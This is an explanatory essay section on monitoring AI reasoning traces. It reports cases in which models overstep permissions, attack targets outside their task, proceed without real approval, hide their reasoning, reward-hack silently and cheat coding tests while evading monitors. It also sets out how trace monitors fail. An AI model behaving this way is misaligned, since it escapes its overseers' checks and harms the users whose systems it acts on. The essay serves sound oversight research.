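The final answer can also omit something that is explicit in the reasoning trace. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that, when it ran its layers more times, sometimes gave shorter final answers that left out the link to a cue in the question, even though the link was still explicit in its trace. A monitor therefore can't rely on the trace or the answer alone.

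Because length matters so much, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies OpenAI's tests to another developer's model, compares models at similar output lengths to show how informative a trace is for its size. But operators choose a reasoning effort, not an output length, so the comparison at equal effort is the relevant one for deciding how far to trust a monitor in use. At medium effort, Astra wrote much shorter traces than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

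### Code and tool calls

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running code, changing files or sending messages. It may decide only the general aim of an action in its reasoning, and decide the rest while writing the code or the tool call.

In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the changes. Astra gave the helper every available permission across the user's chat, source-control and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. The important decision was in these settings, so a trace that mentioned only the helper and its schedule would have shown no problem.

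A monitor for agents has to treat filters, thresholds, default values, permissions and destinations as decisions, and work out what they do. Suppose an agent writes a program that removes duplicate customers from a list but also drops customers with blank addresses. The monitor could reveal this by running the code on a copy of the list.

Discussion of a rule in a trace is also weak evidence that the agent followed it. The UK AI Security Institute read traces from a subset of Astra's simulated security exercises in which it was more likely to go out of bounds. Astra considered the limits of its task in every trace and still often exceeded them. It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out.

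If an agent does a safety experiment badly, the code alone may not show whether it made an honest mistake or underperformed on purpose. OpenAI gives this as a reason to keep the reasoning trace even when monitors can see every action.

### How much weight the trace can bear

Korbak and colleagues recommended trace monitoring in 2025 as an additional safety layer. Misbehaving models often write out their intentions, in phrases such as "Let's hack", and a monitor can catch them. But the researchers call this opportunity fragile, because changes in training or architecture could end it. They also warn that when a model doesn't need to reason in writing, a monitor may catch some misconduct but "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety".

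*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. METR gave three models maths questions they could not solve, along with a clue to the answer. Some clues were trivial, and others took work to decipher. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three where the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

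METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the question, trace and output, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. It caught 99% even for trivial clues, which the models often failed to acknowledge. If 1% of runs used a clue and these rates held, a cleared run would have less than a 0.01% chance of having used one, but only about one in five flagged runs would have done so.

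These results support the argument in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace can leave a hint unmentioned and still be faithful, but they may not carry over to other tasks. The models could not solve these problems, so a right answer without a valid derivation would look odd. A diagnosis or a loan decision has no single derivation, so a model can write plausible reasons for several outcomes. That may be why Bürger and colleagues found influences that left almost no mark in the text.

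*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared written with latent reasoning and found something similar. How well a monitor could detect reliance on a hint depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on the type of reasoning. One relevant feature of the task was whether the right answer constrains the reasoning behind it.

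Critics of current practice say that falling monitorability already weakens developers' safety claims. OpenAI, by contrast, expects "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misaligned behaviour if later models continue the trend.

The critics are partly right, but their objection weakens claims about what the model was thinking more than claims about what it did. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra would have misbehaved more often than Sol only if the monitor's catch rate for Astra was less than 47% of its rate for Sol. A gap that large seems unlikely for acts as visible as deleting data or disabling a monitoring system. In 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, OpenAI found signs in the trace that the model suspected a test, but a model that writes less may well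 suspect tests more often than its traces show.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for trace monitoring to work. The trace has to exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, it has to be readable, and it has to be faithful. The monitor has to catch harmful behaviour, and it has to do so better than it would from actions alone. Each condition depends on the ones before it. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each reported that monitoring was getting harder, but that none disclosed measurements for all five conditions. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, though its traces remained legible and informative.

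### Whether serious misconduct needs written reasoning

Much of the case for monitoring traces depends on the idea that serious misconduct requires too much planning for a model to do without writing it out. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that the hints in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* were easy enough to use within one forward pass, so the results provide little evidence about elaborate scheming, which would require reasoning in the trace.

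As models get better at working without a written chain of thought (CoT), fewer kinds of misconduct require reasoning that a monitor could read. In the UK institute's September tests, the no-CoT horizon on competition mathematics was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 30 minutes for Astra. If planning misconduct resembles competition mathematics, which nobody has shown, Sol would usually have needed to write out its reasoning for a ten-minute step, but Astra would not. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) requires such measurements from developers who rely on monitored traces, as evidence that the model can't cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone. That evidence goes out of date with each new model.

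A task can also need a long reasoning trace even when its harmful part doesn't. An agent may need pages of reasoning to move a database to a new server but hardly any to leave out the audit log. Bürger and colleagues distinguish these needs and hypothesize that monitoring becomes reliable only when the model has to spend many consecutive forward passes mainly on what the monitor is looking for. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

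When OpenAI instructed Astra to conceal what it was doing, Astra sometimes managed to do so on tasks that needed little reasoning, but not on maths problems that took it a thousand tokens or more. So the argument still gives some assurance about long plans, but much less about a short, harmful choice within a long and otherwise ordinary job.

### Responses and their costs

The operator can ask for more reasoning. In OpenAI's 2025 experiments, a smaller model at high reasoning effort could match a larger one at low effort and was easier to monitor. This required more computing and slightly reduced capability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once and did not count the extra waiting time.

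More text isn't always more informative, however. On the tests about destructive actions and patients' opinions, longer traces did not close Astra's gap. In a coding test where models tended to cheat, OpenAI prompted Astra to make its reasoning easier to monitor, but the monitor caught no more of the cheating.

A monitor can also ask the model a follow-up question after it answers, such as whether it used the hint. In OpenAI's tests, this improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was short, and repeating the question helped further. Most of the gain came from the reasoning the model wrote before replying to the follow-up. Monitors that saw only the reply improved less, which suggests that the models disclosed less to the user than in their reasoning.

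A model can also invent a reason when asked for one. If the bank asks why it declined the applicant with the ratio of 1.3, the model might cite a short trading history. The bank can test this by resubmitting the application with a longer history. If the model still declines and approves only when the postcode is changed, the stated reason wasn't the real one. In the earlier experiments with hints inserted into traces, models asked to explain their changed answers usually didn't mention the hints, so a monitor should run a check like this before treating a reason given after the decision as evidence.

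When an action is hard to undo, the operator can block it until the model gives a reason. Suppose an agent tries to delete 400 customer records, and its reasoning trace contains no reason for choosing them. The system holds the deletion, and the agent replies that none of these customers has bought anything since 2022. The monitor can then check the database to see whether that is true of all 400, and whether the agent left out other customers it is also true of. The reason is useful even if the agent invented it, because a deletion that passes the check is at least within the rules. Passing the check still doesn't show why the agent chose those records or what it will do next time.

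Software outside the model has to enforce the hold. In the UK institute's security exercises, Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its trace showed that it had recognized the messages as automated.

A probe on the model's activations can detect considerations that never appear in the text, and OpenAI is investigating this kind of monitoring. In the invented example with 80 missed cases, a probe that caught half of them, with its own 2% false alarm rate, would cut the remaining risk from about 0.8% to 0.4%. If it caught only cases that the trace monitor had already flagged, it would only add false alarms. A probe also has to be trained on labelled examples of the misconduct, and it can detect information that played no part in the decision.

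The last resort is to escalate to a person. Inside OpenAI, the system that monitors Astra pages staff, who can stop a task. In the invented example, 10,000 tasks produced 198 false alarms. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 33 hours of staff time, not counting any review of traces the monitor didn't flag. An operator who also wants people to check decisions missing from the trace will probably have to limit those checks to actions that are hard or impossible to reverse.

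Reviewers also need the right material. Outside customers often get only a summary of the reasoning. In the UK institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated security tasks, so a customer's reviewer would have had little to review on those tasks besides the actions.

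## Training a model to decide within its reasoning

A monitor cannot change the model, but a developer can try to train it to make its decisions within the reasoning trace. If the model decides before the trace begins, it uses the trace only to justify that decision, and a decision made after the trace ends doesn't appear in it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the company wants its models to behave. It allows the reasoning before an answer to be exploratory, but Anthropic wants that reasoning to be continuous with the final response and to reflect the true reasoning behind Claude's behaviour. Anyone can check continuity by comparing the trace with the response, but a trace that justifies a decision made earlier would pass that check. Testing whether the trace reflects the true reasoning takes interventions, such as changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes to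 match.

Training a model to decide within its reasoning matters for decisions that require working out an answer or weighing options, because a monitor needs to see those decisions. For simple recall, such as naming the capital of France, the model already has the answer before it starts reasoning, and a developer gains nothing by preventing that.

### What ordinary training rewards

A reward for the final answer alone is the same whether the model writes out 408 − 13 or does the subtraction silently. In practice, this kind of reward has had mixed effects. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong and colleagues found that RLVR can raise monitorability even though the reward doesn't target it, and they link the rise to responses becoming less varied. Allowing longer responses during training sometimes reduced this gain even while it improved performance, and training on very hard problems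 produced almost no gain. In contrast, OR1 followed the conclusions in its traces less often than the model it came from.

Developers often reward or penalize other features of the output too, which can change the trace. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on small experiments, describes a model that lost reward for mentioning in its output that it had cheated. The model stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning as well. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* gives two possible mechanisms. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalize the habit to its reasoning. The output also depends on the trace, so safe-looking traces may make safe-looking outputs more likely, and rewarding those outputs then reinforces the traces. The paper's two countermeasures improved the balance between monitorability and task performance.

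The bank in the loan example could have this problem if it penalized its model for mentioning postcodes in letters to applicants. The model might then stop mentioning postcodes in its reasoning traces too, even though they still affected its decisions.

A penalty on length has a more predictable effect. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b for 200 steps on graduate-level science questions with a reward that favoured short traces. The average trace on GPQA-Diamond shrank from 71 sentences to 24. A language model then graded the traces for coverage and legibility on Emmons and colleagues' scale from 0 to 4. The combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA-Diamond, from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME and from 3.96 to 3.87 on MMLU-Pro.

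On GPQA-Diamond, the model dropped two thirds of its sentences, and its score fell by less than a tenth. Much of the dropped text was therefore probably unnecessary, unless the grader filled in missing steps itself.

Training a model to stop reasoning as soon as it can answer could move the last step of the computation out of the trace. In the four-step pens trace, the forced answer is already 395 after step 2, although the model doesn't write the subtraction until step 3. If a developer used a correct forced answer as the signal to stop, the model would learn to end its trace at 408 and subtract afterwards, still answering correctly. The developer could keep the subtraction in the trace by also requiring the answer to appear there before the model stops, which would add one step in this example.

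Pachocki and colleagues describe a less direct pressure from reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. Architecture and pretraining affect what a model can do without writing, but these two kinds of training can increase its control over what it writes in its trace, which makes it better able to leave a consideration out.

### Answering from the trace alone

According to Hase and Potts (2026) in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, early attempts to make reasoning more faithful relied largely on prompting, structured reasoning and question decomposition. In question decomposition, which researchers tried in 2023, a model splits a problem into smaller questions and answers them separately. For example, one query might ask for 17 × 24 and the next for 408 − 13, so the model has to write out 408 before the second query. Decomposition doesn't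 change the model itself, which may skip steps again when given the whole problem.

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, put a stricter version of the idea into training. Their model reads the question and writes a trace. They then remove the question, and the model has to predict the answer from the trace alone. The reward is

$$R = \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid T) - \ln \pi_0(a \mid T_0)$$

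where $a$ is the correct answer, $\pi_\theta$ and $T$ are the model in training and its trace, and $\pi_0$ and $T_0$ are the original model and its trace. If the new trace gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the old one 0.2, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39.

The model writes several traces for each question. Training reinforces those with above-average rewards and also makes the model better at predicting the answer from them. A penalty keeps the traces close to text the original model might have written.

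Viteri and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The table compares their models' accuracy, in percent, with that of a similarly trained model that could still see the question when it answered. SVAMP is a set of simple word problems.

| Task | Before training | Question visible | Trace alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
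| Long additions | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| MMLU | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 |
| SVAMP | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 |

Hiding the question lowered scores only slightly except on MMLU, where the score fell by 13 points. The original model's MMLU score was below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of the improvement after training probably came from learning to answer in the required format.

Training did change the traces in a useful way. On the addition problems, before training, Llama listed all the numbers and then gave a wrong total. Afterward, it added them one at a time and wrote down each running total.

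The trained models were also more sensitive to errors in their traces than the models that could see the question, as we would expect, since they had only the trace to work from. Traces by Llama helped Mistral, Phi and even GPT-2 predict the answers, which Viteri and colleagues take as evidence that the reasoning is in ordinary language and not in a private code. That seems right, but a trace that stated the answer would also help GPT-2.

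Removing the question stops the model from bypassing its trace, but it doesn't determine when the model computes the answer. If the pens trace is "17 × 24, then take away 13", the model can still do both calculations after the question is removed. It could also work out 395 while reading the question and then write only that number. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful enough model could store a finished answer in its trace, but argue that on hard problems their models can't compute the answer while reading. This argument weakens as models get better at answering without a chain of thought, and it would hardly apply to GPT-6 Astra on grade-school problems.

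*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes reducing the unseen computation directly, by teaching a model to end its forward passes early on tokens that are easy to predict. With fewer layers available, the model would have to write more down. The proposal came with a call for collaborators, and its benefit for the answer itself is uncertain. The answer is easy to predict and takes few layers after a trace that ends with 395, but it is harder to predict after one that ends with 408, so the model might still use its full depth in the case where a monitor would want it not to.

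### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Anwar and colleagues reward a trace for how much it tells a reader about the model's output. Their measure is conditional mutual information:

$$I(O;T\mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(o\mid x,T)}{p(o\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $T$ is the trace and $o$ is everything the model writes after the trace. The numerator is the probability of $o$ after $T$, and the denominator is the average probability of $o$ over all the traces the model might write for $x$.

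Suppose half the model's traces for a borderline loan application favour approval and half favour declining, and the model approves 90% of the time after the first kind and 10% after the second. Without the trace, each decision has a probability of 0.5. The logarithm is ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59 when the decision agrees with the trace and ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.61 when it doesn't, so the average is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 ≈ 0.37. The average would be zero if the trace made no difference and ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for two equally likely answers, if the model always followed its trace.

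This measure would also be zero if the model approved the application every time, however good its traces were. The same would be true for the pens problem if the model always answered just "395".

In an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) proved that some mutual information between the trace and the output is necessary for the trace to help a monitor, but not sufficient. If $Y$ is the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether an approval breaks the rules, then reading the trace can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2\,I(Y;T\mid x)}$. With 0.02 units of information about $Y$, the limit is 20 percentage points. A trace that determined the wording of a rejection letter but contained nothing about why the bank declined would have high mutual information with the output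 and none with $Y$.

In the October paper, training works as follows:

1. The model writes several traces and outputs for the same question.
2. The software scores each output under every trace in the group. The reward for a trace is the log-probability of its output under that trace minus the log of the output's average probability over the group, divided by the output's length.
3. It caps the rewards of the traces that are already most informative, so that training concentrates on the others.
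4. It uses these rewards to change only how the model writes traces. A separate penalty applies if the model starts to respond differently to the same trace.

The penalty is meant to prevent the model from developing a private code. Without it, the model could raise its score by opening with "Let's see" whenever it was going to approve and "First" whenever it was going to decline. The original model attached no such meaning to these words, so learning to act on them would incur the penalty.

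Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models whose traces had become worse because of other training. In gpt-oss-120b trained with the length penalty, it recovered 56% of the lost score on GPQA-Diamond and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME, which wasn't in the training data, it recovered 24% of the lost score and kept 73% of the savings.

They also used Qwen2.5-7B after training it to pass visible coding tests while avoiding detection by a monitor. A solution counts as cheating if it passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. The table gives percentages.

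| Model | Cheating solutions | Correct solutions | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Information reward alone | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| With the penalty | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

With the information reward alone, fewer than a third of the solutions were either cheating or correct, so most presumably failed even the visible tests. The penalty preserved much more of the model's ability, but the monitor still missed 63% of the remaining cheating.

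Anwar and colleagues paired traces from one version of the model with code written by the other. They found that most of the improvement came from the trained model writing traces that the old model would also have followed with correct code, rather than from admitting to cheating. They call this replacement, as opposed to revelation, where the model behaves as before and discloses it. Replacement is welcome here, but a developer who only wants better traces may also change the model's behaviour.

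A third test used a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned from documents about a fictional company to deny product defects to customers and hide its reasons. Training for mutual information lowered the rate of denials from 55.6% to 24.5% and raised the share of denials that a monitor caught from 39.5% to 93.1%. Applying the same training to a 7B R1 distill whose traces nobody had deliberately degraded made two text monitors and a probe 3–11 percentage points more accurate at predicting unsafe responses on three safety benchmarks.

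These tests measure how well a trace predicts behaviour. Anwar and colleagues also ran a test that bears more directly on where the model decides. They counted the traces in which adding at least one passage changed the probability of the final answer by 0.1 or more. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond, the share of such traces rose from 41.9% to at most 45.5%, and for the compressed version it rose from 37.4% to at most 41.9%. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, and the traces became longer, which gives such passages more chances to occur. So there is good evidence that the method makes traces more informative, but only weak evidence that it moves decisions into them.

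### Training on disrupted steps

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, train on the effect of individual steps. They replace a step with an irrelevant fact from the same general subject, reword it to match the trace, and let the model write the rest. The step's score is

$$s_i = \log p(a\mid q,r) - \log p(a\mid q,r^{(i)})$$

where $a$ is the model's original answer, $r$ the original trace and $r^{(i)}$ the new one. In the pens trace, "143 − 61 = 82" might replace the multiplication, and the model might continue with "82 − 13 = 69". If the probability of 395 falls from 0.9 to 0.03, the score is ln 30 ≈ 3.4.

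They keep new traces with scores between 0.5 and 8, because below 0.5 the inserted fact has little effect on what the model writes, and above 8 the text is usually incoherent. They then fine-tune the model on the text it wrote after the inserted fact, giving more weight to traces with higher scores. This trains the model to continue from an irrelevant fact, but not to produce one.

To preserve accuracy, they also attach the correct answer to some of these disrupted traces. A training example could therefore contain reasoning that leads to 69 and a final answer of 395. Training on these examples rewards answers that don't follow from the reasoning, which may be one reason faithfulness and accuracy trade off in their results. On GSM8K, adding the correct answers raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 39% to 87% but lowered its average score from 3.14 to 1.33.

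The table compares LIFT with models fine-tuned only on final answers. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts.

| Model | GSM8K score | GSM8K accuracy | StrategyQA score | StrategyQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 → 1.71 | 50% → 41% | 0.07 → 0.72 | 77% → 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 90% → 87% | 0.09 → 0.45 | 87% → 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 | 90% → 90% | 0.03 → 0.58 | 87% → 86% |

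All the scores rose, although fine-tuning on bare answers may have made the comparison models less dependent on their reasoning. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral's loss of nine points on GSM8K looks substantial. A truncation test, which LIFT doesn't train on directly, also showed more dependence on the reasoning in every case.

Making a model's answer depend more on its reasoning isn't always better, because it can make the model easier to mislead on easy questions. One StrategyQA question is whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of dance music, at a funeral. Before LIFT, Qwen3-4B answered correctly, and replacing any of its reasoning steps made no difference. After LIFT, replacing a step made the right answer about 20 times less likely.

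### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Hase and Potts's counterfactual simulation training rewards a trace if it helps another model predict what would happen on a slightly different input. It targets decisions that depend on something missing from the trace, such as the applicant's postcode. If the only reason in the trace is that the application is marginal, the other model will wrongly predict the same decision for a different postcode. It can predict the change if the trace includes the postcode as the reason.

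For an original question $x_o$ with trace $r_o$ and answer $y_o$, and an altered question $x_c$ with answer $y_c$, the score is

$$F = \mathbb{1}\big[g(x_o,r_o,y_o,x_c)=y_c\big]$$

where $g$ is the reader's prediction. The training has five steps:

1. Create pairs of questions, either by adding a cue such as the user's opinion or by having a language model write a related question.
2. Run the model on both.
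3. Have the reader predict the second answer from the first question's trace and answer.
4. If the prediction is wrong, ask the model to rewrite its trace, and try up to ten times to get one from which the reader predicts correctly. In the cue setting, the rewrite states the cue's influence openly.
5. Train the model towards the traces that worked and away from those that didn't, then start another round.

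The method doesn't penalize the model for being influenced. In one example, a person asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's doughnut and says they think it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted this opinion in its reasoning, argued that the act was minor, and agreed with the person. After training, it argued in its reasoning that the act was wrong, stated that it would go along with the person's view, and gave the same answer as before.

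The method worked well with added cues. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the reader caught 87% of the answers that a cue had influenced, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The low false-alarm rate matters because a model could otherwise do well by reporting that every cue influenced its answer. The model also improved on kinds of cue not used in training. Accuracy on the questions usually changed by only one or two points.

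Rewriting the traces was also about five times as fast as reinforcement learning alone, which lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187. With rewriting, the average stayed at about 133 words, so a trace can reveal more without being longer.

On the questions written by a language model, the reader's accuracy rose by only about two points. In two of the four datasets, even that gain came from the model's answers becoming more consistent, which made them easier to predict without the trace. Training on either kind of question, those with cues or those written by a language model, didn't help with the other.

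Training also helped less with cues against an answer. For Qwen3-235B, the reader's g-mean (the square root of the score in OpenAI's tests) rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that marked an option as wrong. If a bank trained its model to report when a good reference had swayed its decision, the bank couldn't assume that the model would also report when a bad one had.

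### Rewards that read the trace

All these methods change what the model writes in its trace, which many safety researchers advise developers to avoid. If training penalizes a trace for revealing misconduct, a model can learn to leave the misconduct out of its trace and still commit it. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier experiments differ on how often this happens.

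Google ran into this problem in an existing small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reward put direct pressure on the model's thoughts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the analysis in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, signs of reward hacking (earning reward through an unintended shortcut) in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of reward hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

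If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. Silent hacks would then account for the whole increase, though a monitor reading the traces could still have found most hacks. In a comparable run where the thoughts were not visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the pressure on the thoughts caused the decline in mentions.

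Such pressure can also arise by accident. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety research organization Redwood Research criticizes Anthropic for several such incidents. Redwood warns that if a developer uses an affected model's traces to start training the next one, the new model could partly inherit the obscured reasoning. It also acknowledges that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on trace monitoring, so preserving it wasn't a top priority.

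In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a forum post with the same title as their paper, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reply that their objective needs neither labels nor a monitor and so avoids training against one. This does distinguish it from Google's run, where a model could gain reward by dropping incriminating words. Under an information reward, dropping words that help predict the output lowers the reward, and there is no particular monitor for the model to evade.

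But the reward still shapes the trace, and it doesn't distinguish a more candid trace from one that is only more predictive. Anwar and colleagues write that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its trace. They checked whether gpt-oss-120b had gained control over its trace, and found no meaningful increase on GPQA after adjusting for length. This is reassuring, but it covers only one model after a short period of training.

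Counterfactual simulation training uses a monitor, but it rewards the model for disclosing an influence when there was one. This risks teaching the model which disclosures the monitor checks for. The failure with discouraging cues suggests that the model learned something narrower than a general habit of reporting what influenced it.

### When the trace states a decision made elsewhere

A model can satisfy several of these objectives by writing its conclusion into the trace without reaching it there. Suppose the model decides to decline the application as soon as it reads the postcode. It then writes that the application is marginal, concludes that it should decline, and declines. The trace predicts the output perfectly, so the mutual information between them is as high as if the written reasons had determined the decision. Draft-answer consistency is also perfect, and a second reader would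 get the right answer by copying the conclusion. Hiding the question while the model answers wouldn't prevent this, since the model can still copy "decline" from the trace.

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge in their February paper that a trace can also have mutual information with the output if it is a justification written after the fact or contains part of the output. They worried that training might lead the model to copy its whole output into the trace, but didn't see this happen. One reason they suggest is that the model hasn't fully determined its output while it is still writing the trace. That explanation holds for a long program or a hard calculation, but not for questions where a probe can read the answer before the reasoning starts, such as many recall questions and tool choices.

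A mismatch between the solution in the trace and the final answer is easier to correct. In one of their environments, a checker accepted any negative number as the answer to a maths problem, and a monitor looked for signs of cheating in the trace. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters learned to write genuine-looking solutions and then give answers that exploited the checker. Adding the information reward reduced this, because a genuine-looking solution is little help in predicting an answer that doesn't follow from it. The reward penalizes a trace that points away from the output, but when the trace states the decision correctly, the reward can't detect whether the stated reasons played any part in it.

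To expose such reasons, a tester has to change them separately from the conclusion. For the declined loan, the results might look like this.

| Change | If the written reasons decided | If the postcode decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Empty trace, immediate answer | Often different | Usually the same |
| Reverse only the stated conclusion | May follow it | May follow it |
| Reverse the reasons, delete the conclusion and let the model finish | Usually approves | Usually still declines |
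| New postcode, new trace | Still declines | Often approves |
| New postcode, old trace kept | Still declines | Declines if it copies the conclusion |

Reversing only the conclusion often has a large effect, which shows that the model's answer depends on the last line of its reasoning, but not how the model arrived at that line. Keeping the old trace and changing the postcode is misleading for the same reason, since the postcode may already have influenced the answer through the text of the trace, as the patient's sex did in Bürger and colleagues' diagnoses. The third and fourth changes are the most informative, and they also show whether a model has only learned to write "decline" earlier.

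LIFT comes closest to training on the third change, because it alters a step and lets the model write a new ending. A model that chose its answer in advance would tend to reach it again and get a low score. However, LIFT inserts irrelevant facts, which are unlike the plausible reasons in a loan decision. Swaroop and colleagues also warn that a model could come to look more faithful than it is.

To find out whether the model finished working out its answer after the trace ended, a tester still has to remove the stated answer from the trace and force the model to answer from the rest, even after these changes. Training may have taught the model to write out the last step, but the model can still skip it, and it could easily start doing so again if later training penalizes length.

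A developer should therefore run these tests before and after this training, and again after any later stage, and keep at least one of them out of the reward. Once the reward includes a test, a better score on it may only mean that the model has learned to pass that test.
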